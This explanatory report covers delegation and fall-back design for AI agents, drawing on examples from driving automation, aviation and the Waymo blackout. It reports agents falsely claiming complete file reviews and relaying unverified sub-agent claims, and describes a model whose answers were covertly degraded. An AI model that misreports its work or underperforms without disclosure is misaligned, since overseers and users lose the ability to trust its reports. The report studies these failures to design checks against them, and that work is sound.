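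Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b is 4 m/s². The car behind needs 65.4 metres to stop. If the car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 metres, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres. If the car in front never brakes harder than 4 m/s², it needs at least 50 metres, and the safe distance falls to 15.4 metres. The table also gives the number of 5-metre-long cars that could use one lane.

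| Hardest braking assumed of the car in front | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 15.4 m | about 3,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | about 1,900 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | about 1,600 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | about 1,400 |
| It could stop instantly | 65.4 m | about 1,000 |

Trust makes the road more than three times as useful, but that trust has to be justified. If a car keeps a distance of 15.4 metres and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² after all, they collide about 2.2 seconds later, with the car behind going about 42 km/h faster. The proof that the distance is safe depends on B being right, so somebody has to choose B using evidence about real cars and a judgement about acceptable risk.

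Following distances avoid the problem of circular promises because each car depends on the one ahead, not the one behind. RSS also forbids a car from simply taking its right of way when another driver fails to yield. The car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even when someone else is at fault.

A designer can choose a limit like B for an AI agent. The shop's coding agent might assume that the search tool never returns a page more than a day out of date. A looser assumption, such as a month, would require more checks but still hold in a worse failure. In either case, the agent should check the page's date, because an unmonitored assumption can fail unnoticed. It is much harder to set such a limit on how badly a language model's reasoning might go wrong, since nothing like the physics of tyres and brakes constrains it.

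### Delegating only what someone can verify

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind set out a broad proposal for how agents should hand work to one another. They treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, not just a way of dividing up a task. They ran no experiments, so their recommendations need support from elsewhere.

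Their central rule, "contract-first decomposition", is that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent should split the task into smaller parts until each has a suitable check. The shop, for example, would delegate the price calculation along with past orders whose correct totals are known. *DelegateEval* (2026) later extended the idea to whole platforms, examining whether their agents keep producing verifiable results over a series of tasks.

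Splitting a task does not always make it verifiable. If the task is to make a checkout page pleasant to use, whether it succeeds is still a matter of taste after an agent divides the work into ten parts. Even if every part passes its check, the whole can fail. In the sepsis experiment, each module could work as specified while the finished program missed patients. The rule should therefore also require somebody to verify the combined result.

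#### Stricter terms for what nobody can undo

Tomašev and colleagues want stricter terms for irreversible tasks, such as making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email to someone outside the company. An agent should get explicit confirmation before such an action. Its permission should cover only that task and expire afterwards. When it delegates part of a task, it should pass on only the permissions that part requires.

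They also worry about long chains, in which a person asks one agent, which asks a second, which asks a third. Nobody can expect the person to inspect the third agent's work, so each agent should verify the work of the agent it asked and answer for that work to whoever asked it. At certain points, which they call liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person to renew its authority.

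Liability works as an incentive only if somebody can pay. An AI agent has no money of its own, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a financial stake before they start. In practice, a company would have to provide the money. Signed records of who checked what would help an investigator after a failure, but a signature proves only who made a claim, not that the claim is true.

#### Named backups

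An agreement can name a backup agent to take over automatically if the first agent misses a deadline for proving its progress. This works well when the first agent has stopped responding. It helps less when the first agent returns a wrong answer on time, because the backup takes over only if a check detects the mistake. Even then, a backup that uses the same model may repeat the mistake.

#### Agents that question requests

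Management researchers use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that people follow without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI agents have a wide one, since they tend to comply with anything that does not clearly break a rule. A small misunderstanding can then pass through every agent in a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and to challenge it or ask a person.

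Because most requests are fine, an agent that questions them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one request in 1,000 contains a serious misunderstanding, and that an agent questions 90% of those but also 5% of the others. Only about one question in 56 would then concern a real problem, and the person answering them would probably stop reading carefully. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend asking more often when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They would also let short, routine and low-risk tasks skip most of the procedure, because the overhead would otherwise exceed the value of the tasks.

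#### A sliding scale of authority

In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) models part of this question mathematically. A number α measures how much authority an agent hands over, from 0, where the other agent only makes a recommendation, to 1, where it acts without review. A separate network learns to put more weight on safety in risky situations, which should lower α. Sun has published proofs but no experimental results yet, and takes the definition of a safe decision as given, though this is often the hardest thing to specify.

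Sun also divides responsibility along a chain. If a manager hands 80% of a decision to one agent, which hands half of its share to a second, each agent is responsible for 40%. Sun states that the agents' shares always add up to 100%, but here they add up to 80% unless we also count the 20% that the manager kept. Even then, the shares measure who held authority, which may differ from who made the mistake.

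### What agents report about their own work

Delegation becomes risky when the only evidence of a result is the delegate's own report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a payments program or mathematical proofs. All the files were short enough for every model to read. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

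| What happened | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files but claimed to have read everything | 409 | 35.9% |

More than half of the reviews were misleading. Of the reviews that admitted no gap, only 37% covered every file, so an agent's failure to mention a gap is poor evidence that there isn't one. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had covered every file. The models were not told to deceive anyone and were under no special pressure.

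When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use sub-agents, coverage improved, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A false report can therefore gain credibility as it passes up a chain of agents. The taxonomy in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) lists related failures, including agents that overrate their own work or give sub-agents more authority than the user allowed.

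This problem is easier to solve than most because the software that runs an agent already records which files it opened, so an ordinary program can compare that record with the agent's report. The shop's gate could reject any review unless the record shows that the reviewer opened every changed file. This would catch the simplest false claims, though it would not prove that the reviewer had understood the files.

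#### Choosing a delegate by its own description

Self-reports can also mislead an agent that is choosing a delegate. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten delegates, three of which greatly exaggerated their quality. Always choosing the delegate with the highest claimed quality sent all the work to the exaggerators, who were worse than average. The average result was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random.

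Prakash says that choosing agents by their self-reported quality is reliably worse than choosing at random, but this happened in only 10 of 36 variations of the simulation, mostly when exaggeration was common and large. Choosing by true quality gave 0.95, but the simulation supplied the true figures, which no real agent would have. Prakash also tried three versions of Claude on ten tasks. Choosing by claimed quality gave 8.9 out of 10, while choosing at random and choosing the model known to be best both gave 9.3. Ten tasks are too few to establish much.

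A safer approach is to keep a record of how well each delegate's past work passed independent checks. However, Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The record should therefore compare delegates on tasks of similar difficulty.

Names can also distort an agent's choice of which agents to rely on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the displayed identity of a sub-agent that gave risky answers affected how much the main agent relied on it. Sub-agents with safer answers appeared more often while the main agent was checking, but when it acted, those with risky answers were involved in 60.2% of tasks and those with safer answers in 29.2%. Checks helped only if they came before the main agent adopted an answer.

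### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to treat instructions from agents outside its chain of authority as information, not as commands. If such an agent passes on an approval it had no power to give, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved. Claude also remains responsible for its own conduct within a group, and should not go along with other agents that are drifting towards harm, even if they are copies of itself.

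OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, reaches a similar result with a more general rule. Instructions in quoted text, files or tool outputs have no authority unless someone with authority grants it. A sub-agent's answer usually reaches the main model as tool output, so the rule should normally cover it. Both rules limit whom a model obeys, but they do less to establish which factual claims it should believe. For example, a false report about which files an agent has read contains no instruction for the model to refuse.

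Anthropic and OpenAI use the idea of multiple safeguards differently. Anthropic tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse, as a reason not to refuse too many reasonable requests. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as one part of a wider strategy that includes usage policies, testing and monitoring. OpenAI is describing its own safeguards here more than advising the model on how cautious to be.

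Anthropic's advice that a model need not act as the last line of defence is sensible for a single model. A model that did so would refuse many harmless requests to stop a few harmful ones, some of which another safeguard would have caught. But the advice becomes dangerous if every safeguard follows it. Suppose three independent safeguards each stop 90% of harmful requests, so that 0.1% get through. If each becomes less strict because the other two exist, and stops only 60%, then 6.4% get through, which is 64 times as many. As with the circular promise, each safeguard is relying on others that are relying on it. A safeguard can reasonably be less strict only if the others' catch rates have been measured and don't depend on how strict it is.

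A team of agents may also follow written norms less well than a single agent does. In another experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude models write consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients, and graded the proposals on ethical standards drawn from Anthropic's constitution. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than the model working alone, though the gap was smaller for most of the other models. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the whole team raised the Opus 4.1 teams' scores above the single agent's. The equivalent for the online shop would be to make one agent responsible for ensuring that customers pay the right price, and to let it correct any code that affects the price.

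## What should a system do when a part fails?

A system should take the option that keeps the most work going without making matters worse. That can mean anything from trying again to stopping. Designers need to decide this beforehand, because the system may have only seconds to act, and the part that normally makes the decisions may be the one that has failed.

### Five options, from retrying to stopping

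Retrying is the least disruptive response, and it suits faults that pass by themselves, such as a dropped connection. If the online shop's search tool fails on 5% of calls, independently each time, all three of three attempts will fail only once in 8,000 times. Retrying doesn't help if the cause persists, so the agent software in *EffGen* (2026) retries temporary errors but never refusals, failed logins or invalid requests. Retrying can also do harm if the first attempt worked. If the payment company charges a card but its confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may charge the customer twice, unless both attempts carry the same reference number so that the company can recognise the repeat.

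When many agents retry at the same time, they can turn a brief fault into a long one. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a stress test in which 100 agents lost their model provider at the same moment. All of them waited the same fixed time and then retried together. The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that the attempts spread out.

Switching to a spare works only if the spare has not failed from the same cause and has enough capacity for the extra work. *ContinuityBench* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations moving at once to a backup provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. Even in perfect order, they would need almost seven minutes to get through. When they all retried at the same time, the backup never dropped below its limit. Switching also doesn't help with a wrong answer that no check has detected, which is the weakness of naming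 backup agents in a delegation contract.

If no spare is left, the system may be able to continue with reduced ability, as when the shop goes back to its old checkout page without discount codes. The reduced service must be safe on its own, and users need to know that it is reduced. The system should not continue this way when the missing part is a protection, such as the reviewer. Letting a model freely choose a lesser goal is also risky. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an ordinary program find a route around failed tools, and that a language model pick a lesser goal only when no route remains, for instance when a customer wants a refund and every payment provider is down. The paper argues that nobody can list the possible substitutes in advance. But a team can list those that need approval, such as store credit, which a customer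 who is owed a refund may not have to accept.

A system that asks a person what to do needs someone who is available, understands the situation and has the authority to decide, and it must be able to wait safely for the answer. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far someone could reverse them or make up for them. Its default is to ask before any action in the three classes that are hardest to undo. Assigning actions to these classes takes care, because restoring a file from a saved copy can erase a colleague's later work. Asking is the wrong choice when there is no time, and it works badly when people get more questions than they can properly consider.

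A system can stop safely only when doing nothing is harmless. A coding agent that has published nothing can stop at almost any moment. One that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave them split between the old database and the new one, and an autopilot that switches off in a storm may kill everyone on board.

An agent in the middle of a long task may therefore have to undo its earlier steps before it stops. In the saga pattern, which comes from databases, every step has a matching step that compensates for it. If the shop charges a card and reserves the stock but then can't book a courier, it releases the stock, then refunds the card. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems, SagaLLM and STRATUS, that bring this idea to language-model agents. However, *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's context, but only some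 of its effects on the world. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found rollback to be the rarest capability among agents with lasting memory, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments.

### What any fall-back needs

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a hard turn over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit alarm sounded the command to pull up, and the instructor shouted it over the radio. Then an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the dive's average speed.

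The automatic system had the four things that any fall-back needs. Its trigger was a forecast that the jet was about to hit the ground, and its safe state was level wings and a climb. It acted while there was still time to reach that state, and it did not depend on the pilot, who was the part that had failed. The alarm and the radio calls also had a trigger, but they depended on the pilot.

Teams can estimate how quickly a fall-back must finish. Suppose the shop's monitor compares prices every ten minutes, and an engineer takes 20 minutes to restore the old version. Wrong prices can last for half an hour, which at 200 orders an hour means 100 wrong orders. If the shop can tolerate only 20, the whole fall-back, including detection, has to finish within six minutes, and a program will have to restore the old version. That program should not depend on the coding agent, the agent's model provider,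 or a password stored in the database that has just failed.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture lets a system use a complex part that nobody can verify, with a simple trusted part ready to take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha, one of its developers, explains the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*:

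1. A fast but unverified program sorts a list. The software around it lets it move items, but not add, change or delete them.
2. A simple checker goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead.

The final list is always right, however bad the fast program is.

An aircraft is harder, because no checker can tell whether a steering command is correct. A checker may still be able to tell whether the aircraft could recover afterwards, so Simplex relies on a set of recoverable states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines these as the states from which the simple controller can take over and keep the system within its limits from then on. In every cycle, the complex controller proposes a command and a decision module predicts the resulting state. If that state is recoverable,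 the command goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over, and it can hand control back once the danger has passed.

Some permitted states are unrecoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall, which breaks no rule until it touches the wall. But at 100 miles per hour and two feet away, it can no longer avoid a crash. If its brakes slow it by 8 m/s², it needs 125 metres to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 4.5 metres between checks, so the module has to switch to braking about 129 metres from the wall.

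The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal controller runs new, complex software, while its secondary controller is based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

The guarantee depends on the simple controller still working when the complex one fails. If both run on the same operating system and it crashes, the simple controller can't take over. Sha suggests building the trusted part directly into a separate chip.

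#### Simplex for language-model agents

Simplex seems ideal for AI because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex part works, so a company could replace its model every month without proving anything again. But the recoverable states are difficult to define. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) calls the adaptation to AI "non-trivial" and treats it as an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of AI advice for industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent evaluator but does not claim the formal guarantees.

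For the shop, a state might count as recoverable if an ordinary script could restore the last good version. A bad edit to the code would then be recoverable, but emailing the wrong discount code to 10,000 customers would not be. Small steps can also add up to a state the shop can't recover from. It can refund one wrong charge, but perhaps not 50,000 if it has already spent the money. The system also can't use the laws of physics to predict what a command will do when it runs a program that the agent has just written. For a task such as advising a patient, defining a recoverable state may be impossible, because the harm depends on what the patient does next.

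Sha's sorting example probably applies to AI agents better than the aircraft example does. Suppose an agent plans the shop's delivery routes. A short program can check that every parcel appears exactly once and that no van is overloaded, and the old planning method can take over if the check fails or the agent is late. This works whenever checking the essential properties is much easier than doing the task well.

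Some triggers are also easy to define without knowing which states are recoverable. In tests on older models such as GPT-4o, Yu, Carroll and Bentley saw agents correctly calculate a company's average profit and then repeat the calculation until they ran out of turns. The researchers counted an agent as stuck after three identical tool calls in a row. An ordinary program can detect that, and stopping an agent that has already finished does no harm.

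### The minimal risk condition

Designers of self-driving cars assume that some trips will have to end early. The 2021 edition of J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

The process starts when the car detects a fault or is about to leave the conditions it can handle, for instance because of heavy snow. At level 3, the car asks the driver to take over. At levels 4 and 5, it must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without a driver's help. If its steering and sensors still work well enough, it can leave the road or pull onto the shoulder. Otherwise it may have to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on.

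UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts its own manoeuvre. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. It has to drive that distance safely after something has gone wrong, and then stop. Much of the car's redundancy, such as a second way to brake, is there to make this fall-back possible rather than to complete the trip.

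Stopping a car after a failure minimises the risk but does not eliminate it. A stopped car is still a hazard in a tunnel, on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance, so the system needs to account for where the car stops as well as how soon.

Teams can give an agent a planned end state in the same way. For the shop's coding agent, this might mean that the last good version is live, the unfinished work is in a separate copy, the agent's permissions have expired, and an engineer has a note of what remains to be done. However, no single end state suits agents' tasks the way parking suits nearly every car journey. Returning to the old code is safe if that code works, but not if the agent was repairing a security hole that attackers are already using.

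Handing over to a person is also harder. A driver who looks up can see the road, but an engineer who takes over after an agent has worked for six hours must first find out what it did. Ten seconds would be too short for that, so the agent's system must be able to hold a safe state for as long as the engineer needs.

### Circuit breakers in software

A software circuit breaker cuts off calls to a part that keeps failing. It normally stays closed, letting calls through while it counts failures. After too many failures in a short time it opens, and callers immediately get a prepared response instead of waiting on the failing part. After a pause the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through. If they succeed it closes, and if they fail it opens again.

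*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) tested breakers by injecting faults into systems made of several AI components. The breakers opened after five failures in 30 seconds. On average, a failure spread through 3.8 components without breakers and 0.4 with them.

When an AI component fails, it usually still returns the success code, "200 OK", but with worse content. A circuit breaker for AI therefore can't rely on error codes and has to measure quality, such as the relevance of the documents a search returns. Similar checks placed between components caught 73% of the silent failures that would otherwise have reached users.

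Quality measures raise false alarms, though. Suppose a component handles 60 calls every 30 seconds, and the quality check wrongly rejects 5% of good answers. A breaker that opens after five failures then has an 18% chance of opening in any 30-second period when nothing is wrong. A team would do better to compare the failure rate with its normal level than to copy a fixed count from ordinary software.

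When many agents use one provider, they should share a circuit breaker, as *FailureAtlas* recommends. If 100 agents each have their own breaker, and each breaker needs five failures to open, the provider may receive 500 failed calls before all the agents stop. A shared breaker can open after the first five.

For language-model agents, the test calls in the half-open state should be questions with known answers, since a reply alone does not show that the model has recovered. If the failing part is a check, such as the shop's reviewer, the prepared response must not be an approval. Even a well-designed breaker protects a system only from failures in the parts it calls, so it does not stop an agent from carrying out a bad plan with working tools.

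### Asking when the leading hypotheses disagree

In the designs so far, a person has to specify the trigger. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a system that works out for itself when to ask. An imitator learns to act like a demonstrator, who might be an engineer deciding which code changes to approve. At each step, the imitator does the following:

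1. It weighs a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator by how well each has predicted the demonstrator's past choices.
2. It keeps the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, so a smaller α keeps more of them.
3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives.
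4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is its chance of asking the demonstrator to choose instead.

Here is an invented case with two leading hypotheses:

| | Approve | Reject | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 90% | 10% | |
| Hypothesis B | 70% | 30% | |
| What the imitator does | 70% | 10% | 20% |

If hypothesis B gave approval only a 20% chance, the imitator would ask 70% of the time. If both hypotheses gave each action a 50% chance, it would never ask, even though the demonstrator would be unpredictable, because the hypotheses would give the same probabilities.

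#### What the theorems establish

As long as the true description of the demonstrator is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it. If the demonstrator would never delete the customer database, the imitator won't do so on its own. The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents this as a way to limit hidden aims, because a hypothesis that predicts well until a harmful action becomes possible can make the imitator ask a question but not act alone.

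Cohen and colleagues prove that the true description always stays among the leading hypotheses with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this at least 99%. They also prove that the imitator's behaviour approaches the demonstrator's, that the chance of asking shrinks towards zero, and that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. Because these results don't need a world that restarts after each attempt, as earlier formal results did (for example, by giving a driving agent a new car after every crash), they are more relevant to an agent that can't undo its mistakes.

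#### The assumptions and the cost

The proofs assume that the true demonstrator is on the list of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Choosing α also requires an estimate of w, and they offer no general way to get one. The results about how events unfold also assume that the world reacts to an action the same way whoever chose it. Finally, the method needs an available demonstrator and enough time to wait for the answer, so it would have been useless to the F-16.

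The guarantee about asking is also very weak. If A is the number of possible actions, then:

expected sum of (chance of asking)³ ≤ A(24/w + 12)/α³

With two actions, w = 1/1,000, and α = 1/100,000, the limit on the sum is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. Each step on which the imitator asks with a probability of at least one half adds at least one eighth to the sum, so the theorem allows almost 4 × 10²⁰ such steps.

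In practice, it may ask far less. Cohen and colleagues ran a toy example in which an imitator chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times per run, and no client left. Three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, and it asked on about 4% of these. However, the researchers had made sure that the starting hypotheses included the right one.

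A team could build a simple version of the method by running several language models and asking a person whenever they disagree. But models often give the same wrong answer. When they do, the right answer is missing from the list of hypotheses, and the agent goes ahead without asking.

### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitutes

A fall-back can also be useful when the main model is working properly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. If they flagged a request involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

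Individual users can differ widely from that average. If each session had an independent 5% chance of a fall-back, a workflow of 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of at least one. The online shop would probably see far fewer fall-backs, while a biology laboratory would at first have seen them constantly.

Giving the request to a weaker model is one way to keep working with reduced ability, and Anthropic considered it much better for users than a refusal. It makes sense when the danger comes from the main model's extra ability. According to Anthropic's system card, the fall-back left Fable 5 performing about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Reduced ability can also raise other risks. If the shop uses Fable to look for flaws in its login page and a weaker model takes over, that model may miss some.

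#### The safeguard that users could not see

Under one safeguard, when Fable 5 detected certain requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic made its answers less effective without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what it is asked or make clear that it won't. Fortune reported that within days of the launch, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, the company said it had "made the wrong tradeoff."

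The critics had a good engineering argument as well as a moral one. Users who know that a weaker model answered can check the result or go elsewhere, but if they don't know, they and any agent that reads the answer may treat a deliberately poor answer as the best available and build on it. Only 0.03% of traffic was affected, so hardly anyone would have worked out the cause from the answers alone.

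#### The price of a cautious trigger

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Biology had the widest margin when Fable 5 launched, with almost all biology questions going to the weaker model. Anthropic explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

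On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fall-backs by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable could now help with everyday health questions, lab results and many clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The 85% figure does not measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said it had verified that the classifier would still generally trigger on those requests, but did not say how often.

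#### What the fall-back asks of the systems around it

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that switching models is automatic in the company's own apps, but that developers who use its API have to set it up. The classifiers also examine the files and web pages that the model reads, so an agent using Fable may change models mid-task because of something it found.

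Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a refusal arrives with the code for success, so software that checks only the code will treat it as an answer. Sending the same request to the same model again produces another refusal. If several agents work together, only the one with the flagged request switches to the weaker model, while the others stay on Fable. If the weaker model is overloaded, the request still comes back as a refusal, so developers need a plan for that too. Bricken and colleagues advise recording which model answered each request, so that a team measuring Fable's reliability doesn't unknowingly include answers from the weaker model.

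### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will soon require high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both in the system and in its surroundings. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers may make a system robust through technical redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan.

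The article therefore requires resilience, but redundancy is only one permitted way to achieve it. It does not set a failure rate or require the backup to be independent of the main system. A company could formally comply with a backup model that makes the same mistakes as the main one, although it might struggle to argue that this was as resilient as possible.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

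The Act's introductory text describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its operation safely when it detects an anomaly or leaves its set boundaries (*Recital 75*). A hiring system could simply pause and leave the applications for a person to read. The operator of a power grid can't pause it, so the developers of a grid system will have to find another safe state and show that the system can reach it in time.

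## Why do fall-backs fail when they are needed?

Fall-backs often fail because the event that makes them necessary also overloads them or removes something they depend on. Others fail because nobody has used them for a long time. Both problems can go unnoticed during normal operation.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm its choice before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* traces this precaution to the company's early deployment.

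The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the basic rule worked, but the confirmation process failed. Too many cars requested confirmation at once, the staff fell behind, and cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, summarised a city hearing on the events in March 2026. By its account, over 1,500 cars stalled, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. A stall meant a stop of two minutes or more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The 1,500 may be the number of stops rather than cars, because Fortune (2025) put Waymo's fleet in the city in the "hundreds".

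One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

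Waymo told the hearing that the surge of requests from cars had also slowed its responses to the hotline. The hotline the city used to report blocked roads therefore failed for the same reason as the system the cars used to get help.

#### Waymo and its critics

Everyone agrees that the confirmation requests came in faster than staff could handle them, but there is disagreement about whether Waymo should have expected this. The company emphasised the unusual scale of the outage and said that the requests had worked well in smaller ones. It told state regulators that its cars had blocked first responders in a "small number of instances". When the regulators asked how many cars had stalled, Waymo declined to answer, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

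Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered the conditions foreseeable. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that account for remote assistants being overwhelmed. Smith also argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help hasn't reached a minimal risk condition, so it may belong at level 3 of driving automation, not level 4.

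The critics have the stronger case. Success in smaller outages was weak evidence about a large one, because a larger outage increases the number of cars sending requests at the same time. However, an earlier suspension would mainly have kept more cars from getting stuck. Cars already in areas where traffic signals were out would still have needed somewhere safe to stop.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark traffic signals more decisively. It also says it has revised its response to outages, trained its hotline staff, improved staffing for major incidents and begun prioritising the most urgent problems. At the hearing, it would not say how many staff it had added or commit to adding the city's "avoid the area" notices to its software. A California law now requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

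Outsiders can't easily judge whether these changes are enough. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often their staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Helpers sized for ordinary days

In an invented example, a company has 600 driverless cars and four remote helpers. On an ordinary day, each car needs help about once every five hours, so the helpers receive about two requests a minute in total. Each request takes a helper about a minute, so the helpers are busy half the time. If the requests arrive at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about five seconds. A manager might well conclude that the company has too many helpers.

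Then the power fails, and within ten minutes every car reaches a dark traffic signal and requests confirmation. Requests now arrive at 60 a minute, but the helpers can still answer only four a minute. After ten minutes, 560 cars are waiting for an answer. The average wait is 70 minutes, and the last car waits 140 minutes.

The problem gets worse if a car that crosses one dark signal reaches another five minutes later and needs help again. The helpers release four cars a minute, and each of these drives for five minutes, so only about 20 of the 600 cars are moving at any moment. With eight helpers, about 40 are moving. To keep up with every request, the company would need about 100 helpers, 25 times its usual number.

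Having the cars request help less often would be much cheaper. If they all kept moving, they would cross about 120 dark signals a minute, and four helpers could keep up as long as the cars requested help at fewer than one signal in 30. Requesting help when uncertain is a sensible rule for one car, but it stops working when every car is uncertain for the same reason. The fleet therefore needs a different rule for blackouts and a way to detect them.

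The company can also change where cars wait and which ones it helps first. A car that waits an hour at the kerb inconveniences its passenger, but one that waits in an intersection may block an ambulance. Images from San Francisco showed some robotaxis blocking others, so helpers who answer requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that another is still blocking. Smith suspects that poor queue management in the industry can cause even longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

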